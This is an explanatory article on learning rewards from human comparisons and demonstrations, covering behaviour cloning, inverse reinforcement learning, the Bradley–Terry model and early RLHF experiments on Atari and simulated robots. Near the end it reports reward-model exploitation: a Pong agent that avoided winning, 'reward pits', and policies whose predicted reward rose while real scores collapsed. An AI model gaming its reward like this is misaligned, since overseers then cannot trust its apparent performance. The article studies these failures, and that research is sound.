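# Learning rewards from human preferences: its kinship with imitation learning and the limits of ordinal judgements

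## Why learn a reward instead of copying a demonstrator?

Preference learning trains a machine from people's judgements about which of its outputs are better. A person looks at two attempts at the same task, such as two video clips of a robot pouring water or two answers to one question, and picks the better one. A program uses many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a function that gives any attempt a numerical score. Further training then shifts the machine's behaviour towards attempts with high scores. Developers of language models call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, and use it to turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions.

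In imitation learning, an older approach that does without a reward, people perform the task and the machine learns to do what they did. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026), a survey of learned controllers for machines, describes imitation as a core component of training today's large robot models, often combined with reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error towards a higher reward. The practical question is therefore what a reward adds once a machine can already copy.

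### Terms

The same few terms serve for robots and for language models.

| Term | Meaning | A robot arm loading a dishwasher | A language model answering a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The rule by which a system picks its next action | A network that turns camera images into motor commands | A network that turns the text so far into probabilities for the next word |
| Trajectory | The sequence of situations and actions in one attempt | Everything from the first reach to the closing of the door | The prompt and the complete response |
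| Reward | A number scoring a step | +1 for a plate in the rack, −5 for a broken plate | Usually 0 for every word but the last, then a score for the whole response |
| Return | The sum of rewards over a trajectory | 12 plates racked and one broken: 7 | The final score |
| Reference policy | The policy before preference training | A network that copies human operators | A model that copies sample answers written by people |
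| KL penalty | A charge for moving the policy's output distribution away from the reference policy | A charge for grips that the copy of the operators would hardly ever use | A charge for wording that the earlier model would hardly ever produce |

The KL penalty takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training with the penalty looks for the policy π with the highest value of

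E_π[return] − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(τ) / π_ref(τ))].

Here τ is a trajectory, π_ref is the reference policy, E_π is an average over what the new policy does, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. If the new policy gives some answer a probability of 4% where the reference policy gave it 1%, that answer contributes log 4, about 1.39, and with λ = 0.1 this lowers its reward by about 0.14 points. Answers that have become rarer contribute negative amounts, but the average never falls below zero and reaches zero only when the two policies behave identically. The penalty keeps the new policy near behaviour that people have some experience of judging.

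### Copying, and how small errors grow

Behaviour cloning is the simplest form of imitation. Engineers record what a demonstrator saw and did, then use supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action a from the situation s. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning in robots, gives the usual objective, which in simplified notation is to minimise −E[log π(a | s)] over the recorded pairs. A low value means that the policy gives high probability to the demonstrator's actions. Language-model developers do the same with words in place of motor commands, and call it supervised fine-tuning.

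One advantage of copying a demonstrator is that a demonstration can carry knowledge that nobody could write down as a rule, such as how firmly to grasp a wet cup (an example from *Physical AI*). Copying also takes less training, because the learner has a direct target from the start, whereas reinforcement learning can take thousands or millions of steps of trial and error (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*).

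Copying a demonstrator can fail because a policy's actions affect the inputs it sees next, whereas in ordinary supervised learning a wrong answer on one example has no effect on the next. A robot that steers slightly wrong sees a slightly different road a moment later. The builders of ALVINN, a neural network that steered a van in the late 1980s, ran into this problem. Human drivers stay close to their path, so recordings of their driving contain almost nothing about how to get back to it. A language model that writes a false line early in a calculation has a similar problem, since it has to continue from text that a competent demonstrator would not have produced.

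*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how far the copy can fall short of the expert, and the bound grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose that in situations the expert visits, the copy picks a wrong action with probability ε, and that each of the T steps costs between 0 and 1. The chance that the first slip comes at any given step is at most ε. After the slip, the copy may be somewhere that no demonstration covers, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum cost at every remaining step. Summing over the possible times of the first slip gives ε(T + (T−1) + … + 1), which is of order T²ε. *Curriculum-Based Neighborhood Sampling For Sequence Prediction* (2018) writes the guarantee as J(π̂) = J(π*) + T²ε, where J is the expected total cost, π* the expert and π̂ the copy, though strictly the right-hand side is an upper limit. If a slip affected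 only the step on which it happened, the excess would be Tε. With ε = 0.001, Tε is 0.1 and T²ε is 10 for a task of 100 steps. For 1,000 steps they are 1 and 1,000, and the second equals the highest total cost possible.

Engineers have two common remedies. One is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, from *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The learner runs its current policy, an expert labels the situations it reached with the correct actions, and the learner retrains on the old and new data together. DAgger beat earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the expert, and at playing Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planning program as the expert. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard method. DAgger's drawback is that an expert must be available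 to supply the right actions for situations the expert would never have got into.

The other remedy is action chunking, in which the policy commits to a sequence of actions at each decision. Splitting a task of 500 motor commands into chunks of 50 leaves ten decisions, so the policy has fewer chances to drift. However, the arm reacts late to anything that happens while a chunk runs. Chunking also doesn't fix a fault unrelated to task length. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains that a policy trained to minimise squared error averages over the valid ways of doing a task. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path hits the obstacle. Policies that represent a whole distribution over actions avoid this.

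The T² growth is a worst case, and in 2024 theorists worked out when it can be avoided. One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make a mistake, and the other from how much return a mistake can lose. If the return can never vary by more than R, a mistake can lose at most R, and for a task that simply succeeds or fails, R is 1 however long the task takes. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, a copy therefore falls short by at most R times the probability that it leaves the expert's path at any point in the attempt. Behaviour cloning on whole trajectories, with the logarithmic objective above, keeps that probability low. Given n demonstrations and |Π| candidate policies, including the expert's, the shortfall is of order R · log|Π| / n, which does not contain T.

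If the policy can lose reward at every step, R grows with T, and the shortfall grows in proportion. If the policy uses a separate rule at each step instead of one shared network, log|Π| also grows with T. Consistent with the theory, the shortfall in experiments did not grow with the length of the task, and on Atari games it shrank slightly. These results are compatible with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which assumes that the error per step stays fixed as the task gets longer.

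The survey *Physical AI* gives practical support for a compatible view. A robot with low imitation error can still fail when it runs on its own, because success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it meets. The survey attributes such failures to gaps in the data, chunk length, training choices and the shift between training and use, rather than to supervised learning itself. It adds that learning from human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement-learning methods in the same comparison could not. Compounding error alone therefore seems a weak reason to give up copying, since more or better-chosen demonstrations may fix it.

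### What a reward adds

A better reason to learn a reward is that behaviour cloning records only how the demonstrator acted, and, as Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis put it, one can also ask why. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to answer that question by inferring the reward that would explain the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, set out the problem for behaviour that is already optimal and found that many different rewards fit the same behaviour.

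Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver has to balance speed, following distance, lane changes, and distance from the kerb and pedestrians. Although both could drive competently, they did not believe they could write this trade-off down as a reward. In their experience, engineers adjust such rewards by hand until the behaviour is right. Copying the driver's exact path would not work either, because the traffic is different every time.

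Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The list φ(s) holds facts such as "in the right lane" or "touching another car", and w holds the unknown weights. Write μ(π) for the features that policy π accumulates on average over an attempt, with later steps counting for less, and μ_E for the demonstrator's. The expected return of a policy is then w · μ(π). If μ(π) lies within a small distance η of μ_E, then for every w of length at most 1

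|w · μ(π) − w · μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ η.

The policy therefore does nearly as well as the demonstrator under the true reward, whatever that reward is. To find it, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy and computes the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a new policy on those weights, adds it to the collection, and repeats until no weights put the demonstrator more than η ahead of all of them.

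The method needs fewer demonstrations because the number the guarantee requires depends on the number of features, not the number of situations. Abbeel and Ng tested the method on a grid of 128 by 128 squares with 64 features, where it approached expert performance with far fewer demonstrations than simple copying. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because their plain copier repeated the expert's action in squares it had seen and moved at random everywhere else, whereas a modern network would generalise between similar squares.

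In Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment, one of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles, and the algorithm reproduced all five, at least to the eye. The inferred weight on collisions was −0.077 in the careful style and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, where the driver hit as many cars as possible. In the nasty style, the learned policy scored slightly higher on the collision feature than the human driver (0.133 against 0.117).

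The main advantage of learning a reward is that it can transfer to new situations. If the dishwasher robot is given a rack from another manufacturer, the copied motions may miss, but "plates in the rack, none broken" still applies, and reinforcement learning can look for new motions that achieve it. Likewise, a score for accuracy and clarity applies to questions for which nobody has written a sample answer. Abbeel and Ng appeal to the same idea when they note that the field of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is the most succinct, robust and transferable definition of a task. Their own guarantee doesn't depend on that presupposition. It depends on matching the demonstrator's features, and the algorithm may never recover the true reward. A wrong reward that happens to fit the old rack could do badly on the new one.

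### Showing and judging

A machine that learns from demonstrations depends on the demonstrator, whether it copies actions or infers a reward from them. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say that an imitator is not generally meant to outperform its expert, and that a flawed expert's errors can pass into the policy. Inverse reinforcement learning can partly overcome this limit, because a search for high reward may find better behaviour than the demonstrator's. To do so, it must distinguish actions that served the demonstrator's aims from mistakes. This is difficult because a driver who hits a car by accident can leave the same record as one who hits it deliberately. Some methods help by reducing the influence of unreliable demonstrations, but when people decide which demonstrations are unreliable, they are judging behaviour as well as supplying it.

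A harder limit is that demonstrations are unavailable for some tasks. Hardly anyone could work the joints of a simulated one-legged robot through a backflip, but most people can tell which of two clips looks more like one. Someone who could not summarise a tax ruling may still notice that one summary leaves out the deadline. Comparing results requires only the ability to judge them, and Abbeel and Ng already relied on that ability in a small way. They ran their algorithm for 30 rounds on each driving style, and a person then looked over the resulting policies and picked one.

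Such a choice is an ordinal judgement, which ranks one option above the other. A cardinal judgement also shows how much better it is, for instance by marking one answer 9 out of 10 and the other 4. Preference learning mostly uses ordinal judgements, partly because two people who agree on which answer is better may still use the marking scale differently, for example if one of them never gives more than 7.

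The case for judging over demonstrating ultimately rests on oversight, meaning people's ability to judge a system's behaviour and correct it through that judgement. People can use demonstrations to correct a system only as far as their own skill at the task allows. Comparisons require only that they can tell better behaviour from worse, which for backflips and summaries lets them correct much more than they could demonstrate. The size of this advantage varies by task, since anyone can see that a robot has fallen over but very few people can spot a gap in a long proof.

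## In what sense are a demonstration and a comparison the same kind of evidence?

A demonstration and a comparison are both choices, though they call on different abilities. Someone who carries a cup steadily across a room could have hurried, and someone who picks the first of two clips could have picked the second. If people usually choose the option with the higher return, a learner can infer the reward from either kind of choice. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) express this idea as one formula, in which a demonstration and a comparison differ only in the set of options the person chose from.

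### One formula for both

Write C for the set of options, c for the option the person picks, and r(c) for its return. The probability of the choice is

P(c | r, C) = exp(β r(c)) / Σ exp(β r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. This is Boltzmann-rational choice. With β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows the best option takes nearly all the probability.

Suppose that C contains every trajectory the person could have produced. The probability of a demonstration τ_D is then exp(β r(τ_D)) divided by the sum of the same expression over all trajectories. This is maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who defined a single normalised distribution over whole sequences of decisions. If C contains just two trajectories, A and B, dividing top and bottom by exp(β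 r(A)) leaves

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β (r(A) − r(B)))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. RLHF uses it to fit reward models.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) draws the same connection for language models. Inverse reinforcement learning models the choice of one response over all possible responses, and RLHF models the choice between two. The derivation starts from the policy that maximises return under a KL penalty. This policy gives a response y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/λ), so 1/λ takes the place of β. Because of the extra factor π_ref, the two-option case matches Bradley–Terry only if the reference policy gives both responses the same probability.

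Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that a person's return falls short of the best by some amount ε on average. Of the distributions over choices that fit this assumption, the Boltzmann distribution has the highest entropy, meaning it adds no further assumption about the person. Each value of ε corresponds to one value of β. Zeng and colleagues describe an older argument, in which people perceive each return with a random error and pick whatever looks best. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the result is the same formula. Neither argument is evidence that people really choose this way, because the first only keeps assumptions to a minimum and the second needs errors of one particular shape.

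### Carrying a cup

Suppose a robot is learning to carry a full cup and has only three ways to do it. With β = 1, the probabilities are as follows.

| Way of carrying | Return r | exp(r) | Probability as a demonstration | Probability in a comparison of steady and hurried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 0.731 |
| Hurried | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 0.269 |
| With a spill | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | Not an option |

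A person who chooses like this earns 1.58 on average, so ε is 0.42. The ratio of steady to hurried is the same in both columns, because under this model removing the spill doesn't affect the odds between the other two.

For a person who never errs, a demonstration is equivalent to a set of comparisons. The demonstration implies that steady is at least as good as each alternative, and each comparison implies one of those inequalities. With noise, the two are no longer exactly equivalent. The probability of preferring steady to a spill is 0.881, so two independent comparisons would both favour steady with probability 0.731 × 0.881 = 0.644, while the demonstration has probability 0.665.

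Demonstration probabilities also depend on how we count the options. If we count carrying steadily with the left hand and with the right hand as separate trajectories, each with return 2, the probability of a steady demonstration rises from 0.665 to 0.799, although the person's tastes are the same. The probability that the person prefers one steady clip to one hurried clip stays at 0.731.

### Pushes and off switches

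Returns are defined for trajectories, and a push on a robot's arm is not a trajectory. Jeon and colleagues therefore add a grounding function, which maps each option to a trajectory. When a person pushes the arm in mid-movement, the options are all the pushes they could have given. The function maps each push to the robot's planned path, bent smoothly through the arm's new position with both ends fixed. A push that lowers the arm towards the table thus counts as choosing the resulting path over the paths other pushes would have produced.

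Switching the robot off is simpler still, since the person can only press the button or leave it alone. A person who presses it chooses the trajectory so far followed by standing still, and one who leaves it alone chooses whatever the robot was about to do, so the off switch is a comparison between stopping and continuing. Suppose continuing would spill the cup (return 0) and stopping would leave it full but undelivered (return 0.5, say). A person with β = 1 then presses the button with probability 0.622. The model also counts not pressing as a choice, so the robot would treat it as mild evidence that continuing was better. That inference is reasonable if the person was watching, but badly wrong if they had left the room.

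The choice formula suits choices between behaviours, which are ordinal judgements, but it fits some other feedback less well. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) puts six kinds of feedback into the same formalism, including ratings, where a person scores one trajectory on a scale. Every possible score has the same grounding, the trajectory itself, so the choice formula alone would make all scores equally probable whatever the reward. A learner therefore needs a further rule that links scores to returns.

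### How each observation changes the reward

The practical difference between demonstrations and comparisons appears when a program fits a reward to them. Take a linear reward with weights w, as in Abbeel and Ng's method: r(τ) = w · φ(τ), where φ(τ) is now the total of each feature over the trajectory. The program looks for the weights that make the observed choices most probable, and it does so by following the gradient of the log-probability. For a demonstration,

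log P(τ_D) = β w · φ(τ_D) − log Σ exp(β w · φ(τ)).

Differentiating the second term gives the features of every trajectory, weighted by the trajectory's probability. The gradient is therefore

β (φ(τ_D) − Σ P(τ) φ(τ)),

or β times the demonstrated features minus the features the model expects. Over many demonstrations it reaches zero when the expected features equal the demonstrator's average. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm aimed at the same match. The maximum-entropy version also settles which of the many matching distributions to use, by taking the most random one.

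For a comparison, the same rule gives φ(A) − P(A) φ(A) − P(B) φ(B) inside the brackets. Since P(A) = 1 − P(B), the gradient simplifies to

β P(B) (φ(A) − φ(B)).

P(B) is the probability of the choice the person did not make. If the model was already confident that the person would pick A, P(B) is close to zero and the weights barely move, whereas a surprising answer moves them a lot.

If each way of carrying the cup in the example has its own weight, a steady demonstration pushes the weights for steady, hurried and spill by +0.335, −0.245 and −0.090. A comparison in which steady beats hurried pushes them by +0.269, −0.269 and 0. The weight for spill doesn't change because the comparison doesn't include a spill.

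The sum over trajectories is easy to compute when there are only three. A robot that picks one of ten moves at each of 50 steps has 10⁵⁰ possible trajectories. Llama 3, one of Meta's language models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it has more than 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. No program can add up that many terms, so it has to estimate the expected features from a sample. The usual method relies on the fact that probabilities proportional to exp(β r) describe the policy that maximises return plus an entropy bonus of weight 1/β. The program trains a policy by reinforcement learning on the current reward, runs it, and averages the features of the resulting trajectories. The policy needs more training each time the reward weights change, so reinforcement learning becomes an inner loop of fitting the reward. Shortcuts such as approximating the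 sum near the demonstration or reweighting samples from another distribution introduce their own errors.

A comparison needs none of this, because its sum has only two terms and the program already has both trajectories. Fitting a reward model to comparisons is therefore ordinary supervised learning, and the reinforcement learning can start after the reward model is ready. This is a large part of the practical appeal of comparisons, apart from how easy people find them.

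### Which observation is more informative?

Suppose the robot's program is given the returns 2, 1 and 0, but not which way of carrying has which return. It assigns a probability of 1/6 to each of the six possible orderings. With β = 1, a demonstration then provides 0.38 bits of information about the ordering on average, and a comparison of steady with hurried provides 0.26. (Identifying the ordering with certainty would take 2.58 bits.) The demonstration is more informative, though by less than one might expect from a choice among all three options.

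In simulations by Jeon and colleagues, a program inferred a three-feature reward on 25-by-25 grids. Demonstrations narrowed down the possible rewards quickly at first but then added little, while comparisons worked more slowly but eventually narrowed them further. When the program could choose which to request, it did best by asking for demonstrations early and comparisons later. However, the simulated person never made mistakes, and each answer ruled out every reward inconsistent with it.

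When people are noisier, comparisons can instead be more informative than demonstrations. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated the information from the best available query of each kind and found that comparisons gave more information at low β, even when β was the same for both. They attribute this to the many uninformative options that a noisy demonstrator might choose, which a comparison can leave out.

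The cup example can reproduce the effect if we add 17 idle movements, such as waving the gripper without touching the cup, and the robot's program already assigns each of them a return of 0. With β = 1, the demonstrator makes one of these idle movements about 60% of the time, and the average information in a demonstration falls to 0.15 bits, while the comparison still provides 0.26 bits. With β = 3, the demonstrator hardly ever idles, and the demonstration again provides more information than the comparison, at 1.24 bits against 0.81. Whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is and on how many pointless movements they could make.

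### Telling expert from learner

If the two kinds of evidence are this similar, we should be able to turn demonstrations into comparisons. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016, nearly does this. It trains a discriminator network to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's, and trains the policy network by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for behaviour that the discriminator classes as the expert's. Training alternates between the two, so the discriminator's task gets harder as the policy improves.

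Let f(τ) be the discriminator's score for a trajectory and σ(f(τ)) its probability that the expert produced it, where σ is the logistic function. For an expert trajectory τ_E and a learner's trajectory τ_L, the discriminator's training minimises

−log σ(f(τ_E)) − log σ(−f(τ_L)).

If a person had compared the two and preferred the expert's, a Bradley–Terry reward model (with β = 1) would minimise

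−log σ(f(τ_E) − f(τ_L)).

Training a discriminator and training a reward model both raise the expert's score and lower the learner's. The discriminator has to score the expert above zero and the learner below it, while the reward model is trained only on the difference between the two scores.

Zeng and colleagues describe a method for language models that uses the second form directly. It treats each demonstration as the preferred response and the model's own answer to the same prompt as the rejected one. If the method only maximised the difference f(τ_E) − f(τ_L), with the learner's policy kept optimal for the current reward, its gradient would be the maximum-entropy gradient, demonstrated features minus expected features. The logistic function weights that gradient by the probability of the other choice, as in a comparison, and stops the scores from growing without limit. Zeng and colleagues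 tried the method on a version of the model Mistral 7B that had already been through supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. Two rounds raised its average on MT-Bench, an 80-question test of conversation, from 5.37 to 6.60 out of 10. This is one small model, but the gain required no new demonstrations and no human comparisons.

The label in these manufactured comparisons always favours the expert, even where the learner's answer is better, whereas a human judge could prefer the learner's answer. Zeng and colleagues accept this because they assume the demonstrations are of high quality. GAIL is also limited to matching the expert. When the learner's behaviour is indistinguishable from the expert's, the best possible discriminator gives every trajectory a probability of one half, so the learner can no longer use its score to improve. To outperform the demonstrator, the learner needs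 some information about which behaviour is better, such as a ranking of the demonstrations.

### What the shared formula assumes

The formula uses the same r for demonstrations and comparisons, but people may not apply the same reward to both. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. For example, a driver who speeds may well want a robot taxi to keep to the speed limit. In that case the demonstrations are good evidence about one reward and the comparisons about another, and no choice of β or C reconciles them.

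Treating a demonstration as a choice among trajectories also assumes that the person controls what happens. Ghosal and colleagues note that when chance affects the outcome, a person can choose only actions. Someone who slips on a wet floor and spills what they were carrying did not choose that trajectory over one without a spill. Their model of a demonstration therefore multiplies the probabilities of the individual actions, and each probability depends on the return the person could expect from that point on. The problem doesn't arise for a language model, because the word it chooses is always the word that appears next.

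Demonstrations and comparisons can also differ in how noisy they are, which β represents. Many earlier systems set β to 1 or used one value for all feedback, even though carrying a cup is harder than judging a clip of someone carrying it. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each kind of feedback when they multiply the probabilities of mixed observations. Since β always appears multiplied by the return, a learner with one kind of data can often make up for a wrong β by rescaling the reward, but with two kinds, the ratio of their βs determines how much each one counts.

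Overestimating β is the more dangerous mistake. Under the true reward, the probability that the demonstrator hurries is 0.245 if β = 1 but 0.007 if β = 5, so a robot that wrongly assumes β = 5 nearly rules out the true reward after one lapse. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of the true reward falls exponentially when β is overestimated, and that for a person who never errs, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed β. They also tested seven people, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five rewards. Estimating β from each person's other answers improved what the program inferred from demonstrations and did not worsen what it inferred from comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The researchers had deliberately made the controls for demonstrating slippery, so the study is stronger evidence that β can differ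 between the two tasks than that judging is always more reliable. In their simulations, a fitted β helped with short-sighted people but not with over-optimistic ones, whose errors follow a pattern that a noise level can't express.

Limited skill can also remove options altogether, which is harder to correct for. A clumsy demonstrator who can carry the cup steadily will still do so more often than anything else, and more demonstrations will make this clear, but one whose hands shake too much will never do it, however many demonstrations the robot records. Suppose the best such a person can manage is to hurry, and they do. If the program correctly assumes that the options were hurried and spill, the probability it gives to the true ordering rises from 0.167 to 0.244. If it assumes that all three were available, the probability falls to 0.122, and hurried becomes the option most likely to have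 the highest return. If it assumes a choice between steady and hurried, the probability falls to 0.090.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this kind of mistake in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. In their everyday example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because they never noticed the cheap ones, and a robot concludes that they like flashy packets. In simulated grids with patches of lava, they measured how much return a robot lost by being wrong about which options the person had. Where the best route was missing from the person's options and the robot's list contained all of those options and more, the average loss was 0.23. Where the two lists only partly overlapped, the average was 2.06 and the largest loss was 24.7. The worst cases occur when the person's choice is the worst item on the robot's list, because the robot then infers something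 close to the opposite of the true reward.

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a long list of assumed options. This fits the cup example, where the long list did some harm but less than the overlapping one. The advice is tentative because they drew most of the lists at random and the median loss was zero for every type of mistake. Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the program shows the person both options, though a judge who skims one of them still hasn't properly chosen between the two. Jeon and colleagues note that demonstrations let people search through far more options than anyone could show them, but the designer has to guess what those options were.

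## How do robots learn from demonstrations and comparisons together?

Demonstrations and comparisons have different weaknesses, so robot researchers often use both. A demonstration can take a robot to parts of a task that it would never reach by random movement, and comparisons can then steer it towards behaviour that the demonstrator could not manage. Researchers developed the basic designs between 2017 and 2020, mostly on video games and simulated robots. The complete designs are no longer used, but current robots still use many of their components.

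### Learning from comparisons alone

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used no demonstrations at all. Their procedure repeats four steps.

1. The policy acts in a game or simulator, and the program cuts clips of one to two seconds from its trajectories.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls a tie, or answers that they can't tell, in which case the program drops the pair.
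3. The program fits a reward model to the answers by supervised learning.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to collect more of the predicted reward, which leads to new behaviour and so to new clips.

The reward model scores every step, but people compare whole clips, so the program puts each clip's total score into the Bradley–Terry formula, with β = 1. Training therefore has to find step scores whose sums fit people's answers across many clips. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because a tired judge can click on the wrong clip however obvious the choice is. If one clip leads by 6 points and the judge picks the other, the plain formula gives that answer a probability of 0.0025 and a loss (the negative logarithm of the probability) of 6.0. Allowing for random answers raises the probability to 0.052 and lowers the loss to 3.0, so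 a single mistake distorts the reward model less.

The first experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, hopping and balancing a pole. With 700 human comparisons per task, a quarter of them between movements of an untrained policy, the robots performed nearly as well as those trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. The researchers also had a program answer the comparisons using the true reward. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient on most tasks, but they were better on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the judges had instructions to favour clips in which the robot stood upright. The evidence from human judges is limited, because there was only one run per task and one of the researchers did the judging on two tasks.

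Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons each. The policy improved substantially on most of them but often fell short of reinforcement learning on the true score. In Q*bert it never got past the first level with human judges, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, the policy trained on human comparisons did better than one trained on the true score. The judges tended to favour any progress towards overtaking a car, while a policy learning from the score has to overtake by luck before it can learn anything.

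Christiano and colleagues then trained simulated robots to do things for which no reward existed. A one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons that the researchers made in less than an hour. Another robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. Judges needed three to five seconds for each comparison. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons would have cost about $36, compared with about $25 for the computing.

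The repetition was essential. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model learned only from the behaviour of an unskilled policy. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, so the rallies went on and on. Judges making fresh comparisons can mark down such behaviour as soon as it appears.

### Choosing what to ask

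Comparisons supply little information, even at one answer every four seconds. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) estimate that they supply a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. A program can try to get more information from each answer by choosing the pair carefully. Christiano and colleagues fitted three reward models to different samples of the answers, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and showed people the pairs on which the three models' predictions differed most.

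Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, had a more principled rule for rewards of the linear form w · φ(τ). Their program keeps a probability distribution over the weights w. If a person never errs, the answer "A is better than B" rules out all weights for which w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) is negative, so every question cuts the space of possible weights in two. With a noisy person, an answer only makes some weights less probable. The program looks for the pair of trajectories whose less useful answer would still remove as much probability as possible. With Bradley–Terry probabilities, it maximises

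min( E[1 − P(A preferred | w)], E[1 − P(B preferred | w)] ),

where E averages over the current distribution of w. The best possible value is one half. The program also generates the two trajectories itself, so it isn't restricted to clips that some policy happened to produce.

A program can use demonstrations to decide which comparisons to ask a person about first. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses them to form a coarse initial belief about the reward and to guide the questions that follow. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık and colleagues, 2020) develops the idea with a criterion that favours questions whose answers the program can't predict but the person would find easy to give.

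In the cup-carrying example from the previous section, the robot's program is given that steady, hurried and spill have returns of 2, 1 and 0 in some order, and that β is 1. The table gives the value of each question before and after one demonstration of steady carrying.

| Question | Information before the demonstration (bits) | Information after it (bits) | Probability removed by the less useful answer, after it |
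|---|---|---|---|
| Steady or hurried? | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Steady or spill? | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Hurried or spill? | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Two identical clips | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

The demonstration suggests that steady is best but doesn't help order the other two, so the program should now ask about those. The last row shows a flaw in the removal rule when it uses Bradley–Terry probabilities. If two clips are identical, either answer halves the weight of every candidate, which looks like progress but leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. Measuring how much information an answer provides avoids this mistake.

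Evidence that choosing questions carefully helps is mixed. In numerical experiments, Palan and colleagues found that combining demonstrations with comparisons was significantly more efficient than a standard active method without demonstrations. Results were worse for neural-network reward models. In some of Christiano and colleagues' tasks, picking pairs by how much the networks disagreed about them worked worse than picking at random. Ibarz and colleagues went back to random pairs because using disagreement brought no improvement and slowed training. A likely reason is that disagreement between three networks is only a rough guide to how much they would learn from a person's answer.

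### Copy first, then compare

Ibarz and colleagues gave the 2017 loop a better starting point by first training the policy on human demonstrations with behaviour cloning. They then collected comparisons of the policy's behaviour and continued with reinforcement learning on the learned reward while collecting more comparisons. Throughout training, an extra term in the objective kept the demonstrators' actions rated above the alternatives. In one version, the program also created comparisons by pairing early clips of the policy with clips from the demonstrations and labelling the demonstration as better.

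They tested this on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons per game, most of them answered by a program that knew the true score. The combination beat pure imitation in every game except Private Eye. With only about 1,000 comparisons, it still beat imitation in seven games, and in Pong and Enduro it exceeded human performance, which even perfect imitation could not do.

How much the demonstrations added depended on how hard the game was to explore. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress, since a policy that never finds the first key gives the judge nothing useful to compare. In Q*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play. But they hurt in Enduro, where the expert played poorly. The manufactured comparisons hurt in Breakout, because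 the human players' clips were labelled as better even though those players never tunnelled behind the wall.

In Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, answers from human judges gave clearly worse results than the program's answers. People tended to favour clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This led the reward model to create what the researchers call "reward pits", places where the player repeated the same fruitless movements. Demonstrations guided the policy more reliably than comparisons did.

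Ibarz and colleagues also tested whether a finished reward model could train a new policy without further comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new policy did much worse than the original. Its predicted reward rose while its real score collapsed, because people were no longer marking down the loopholes it found.

### Ranking the demonstrations

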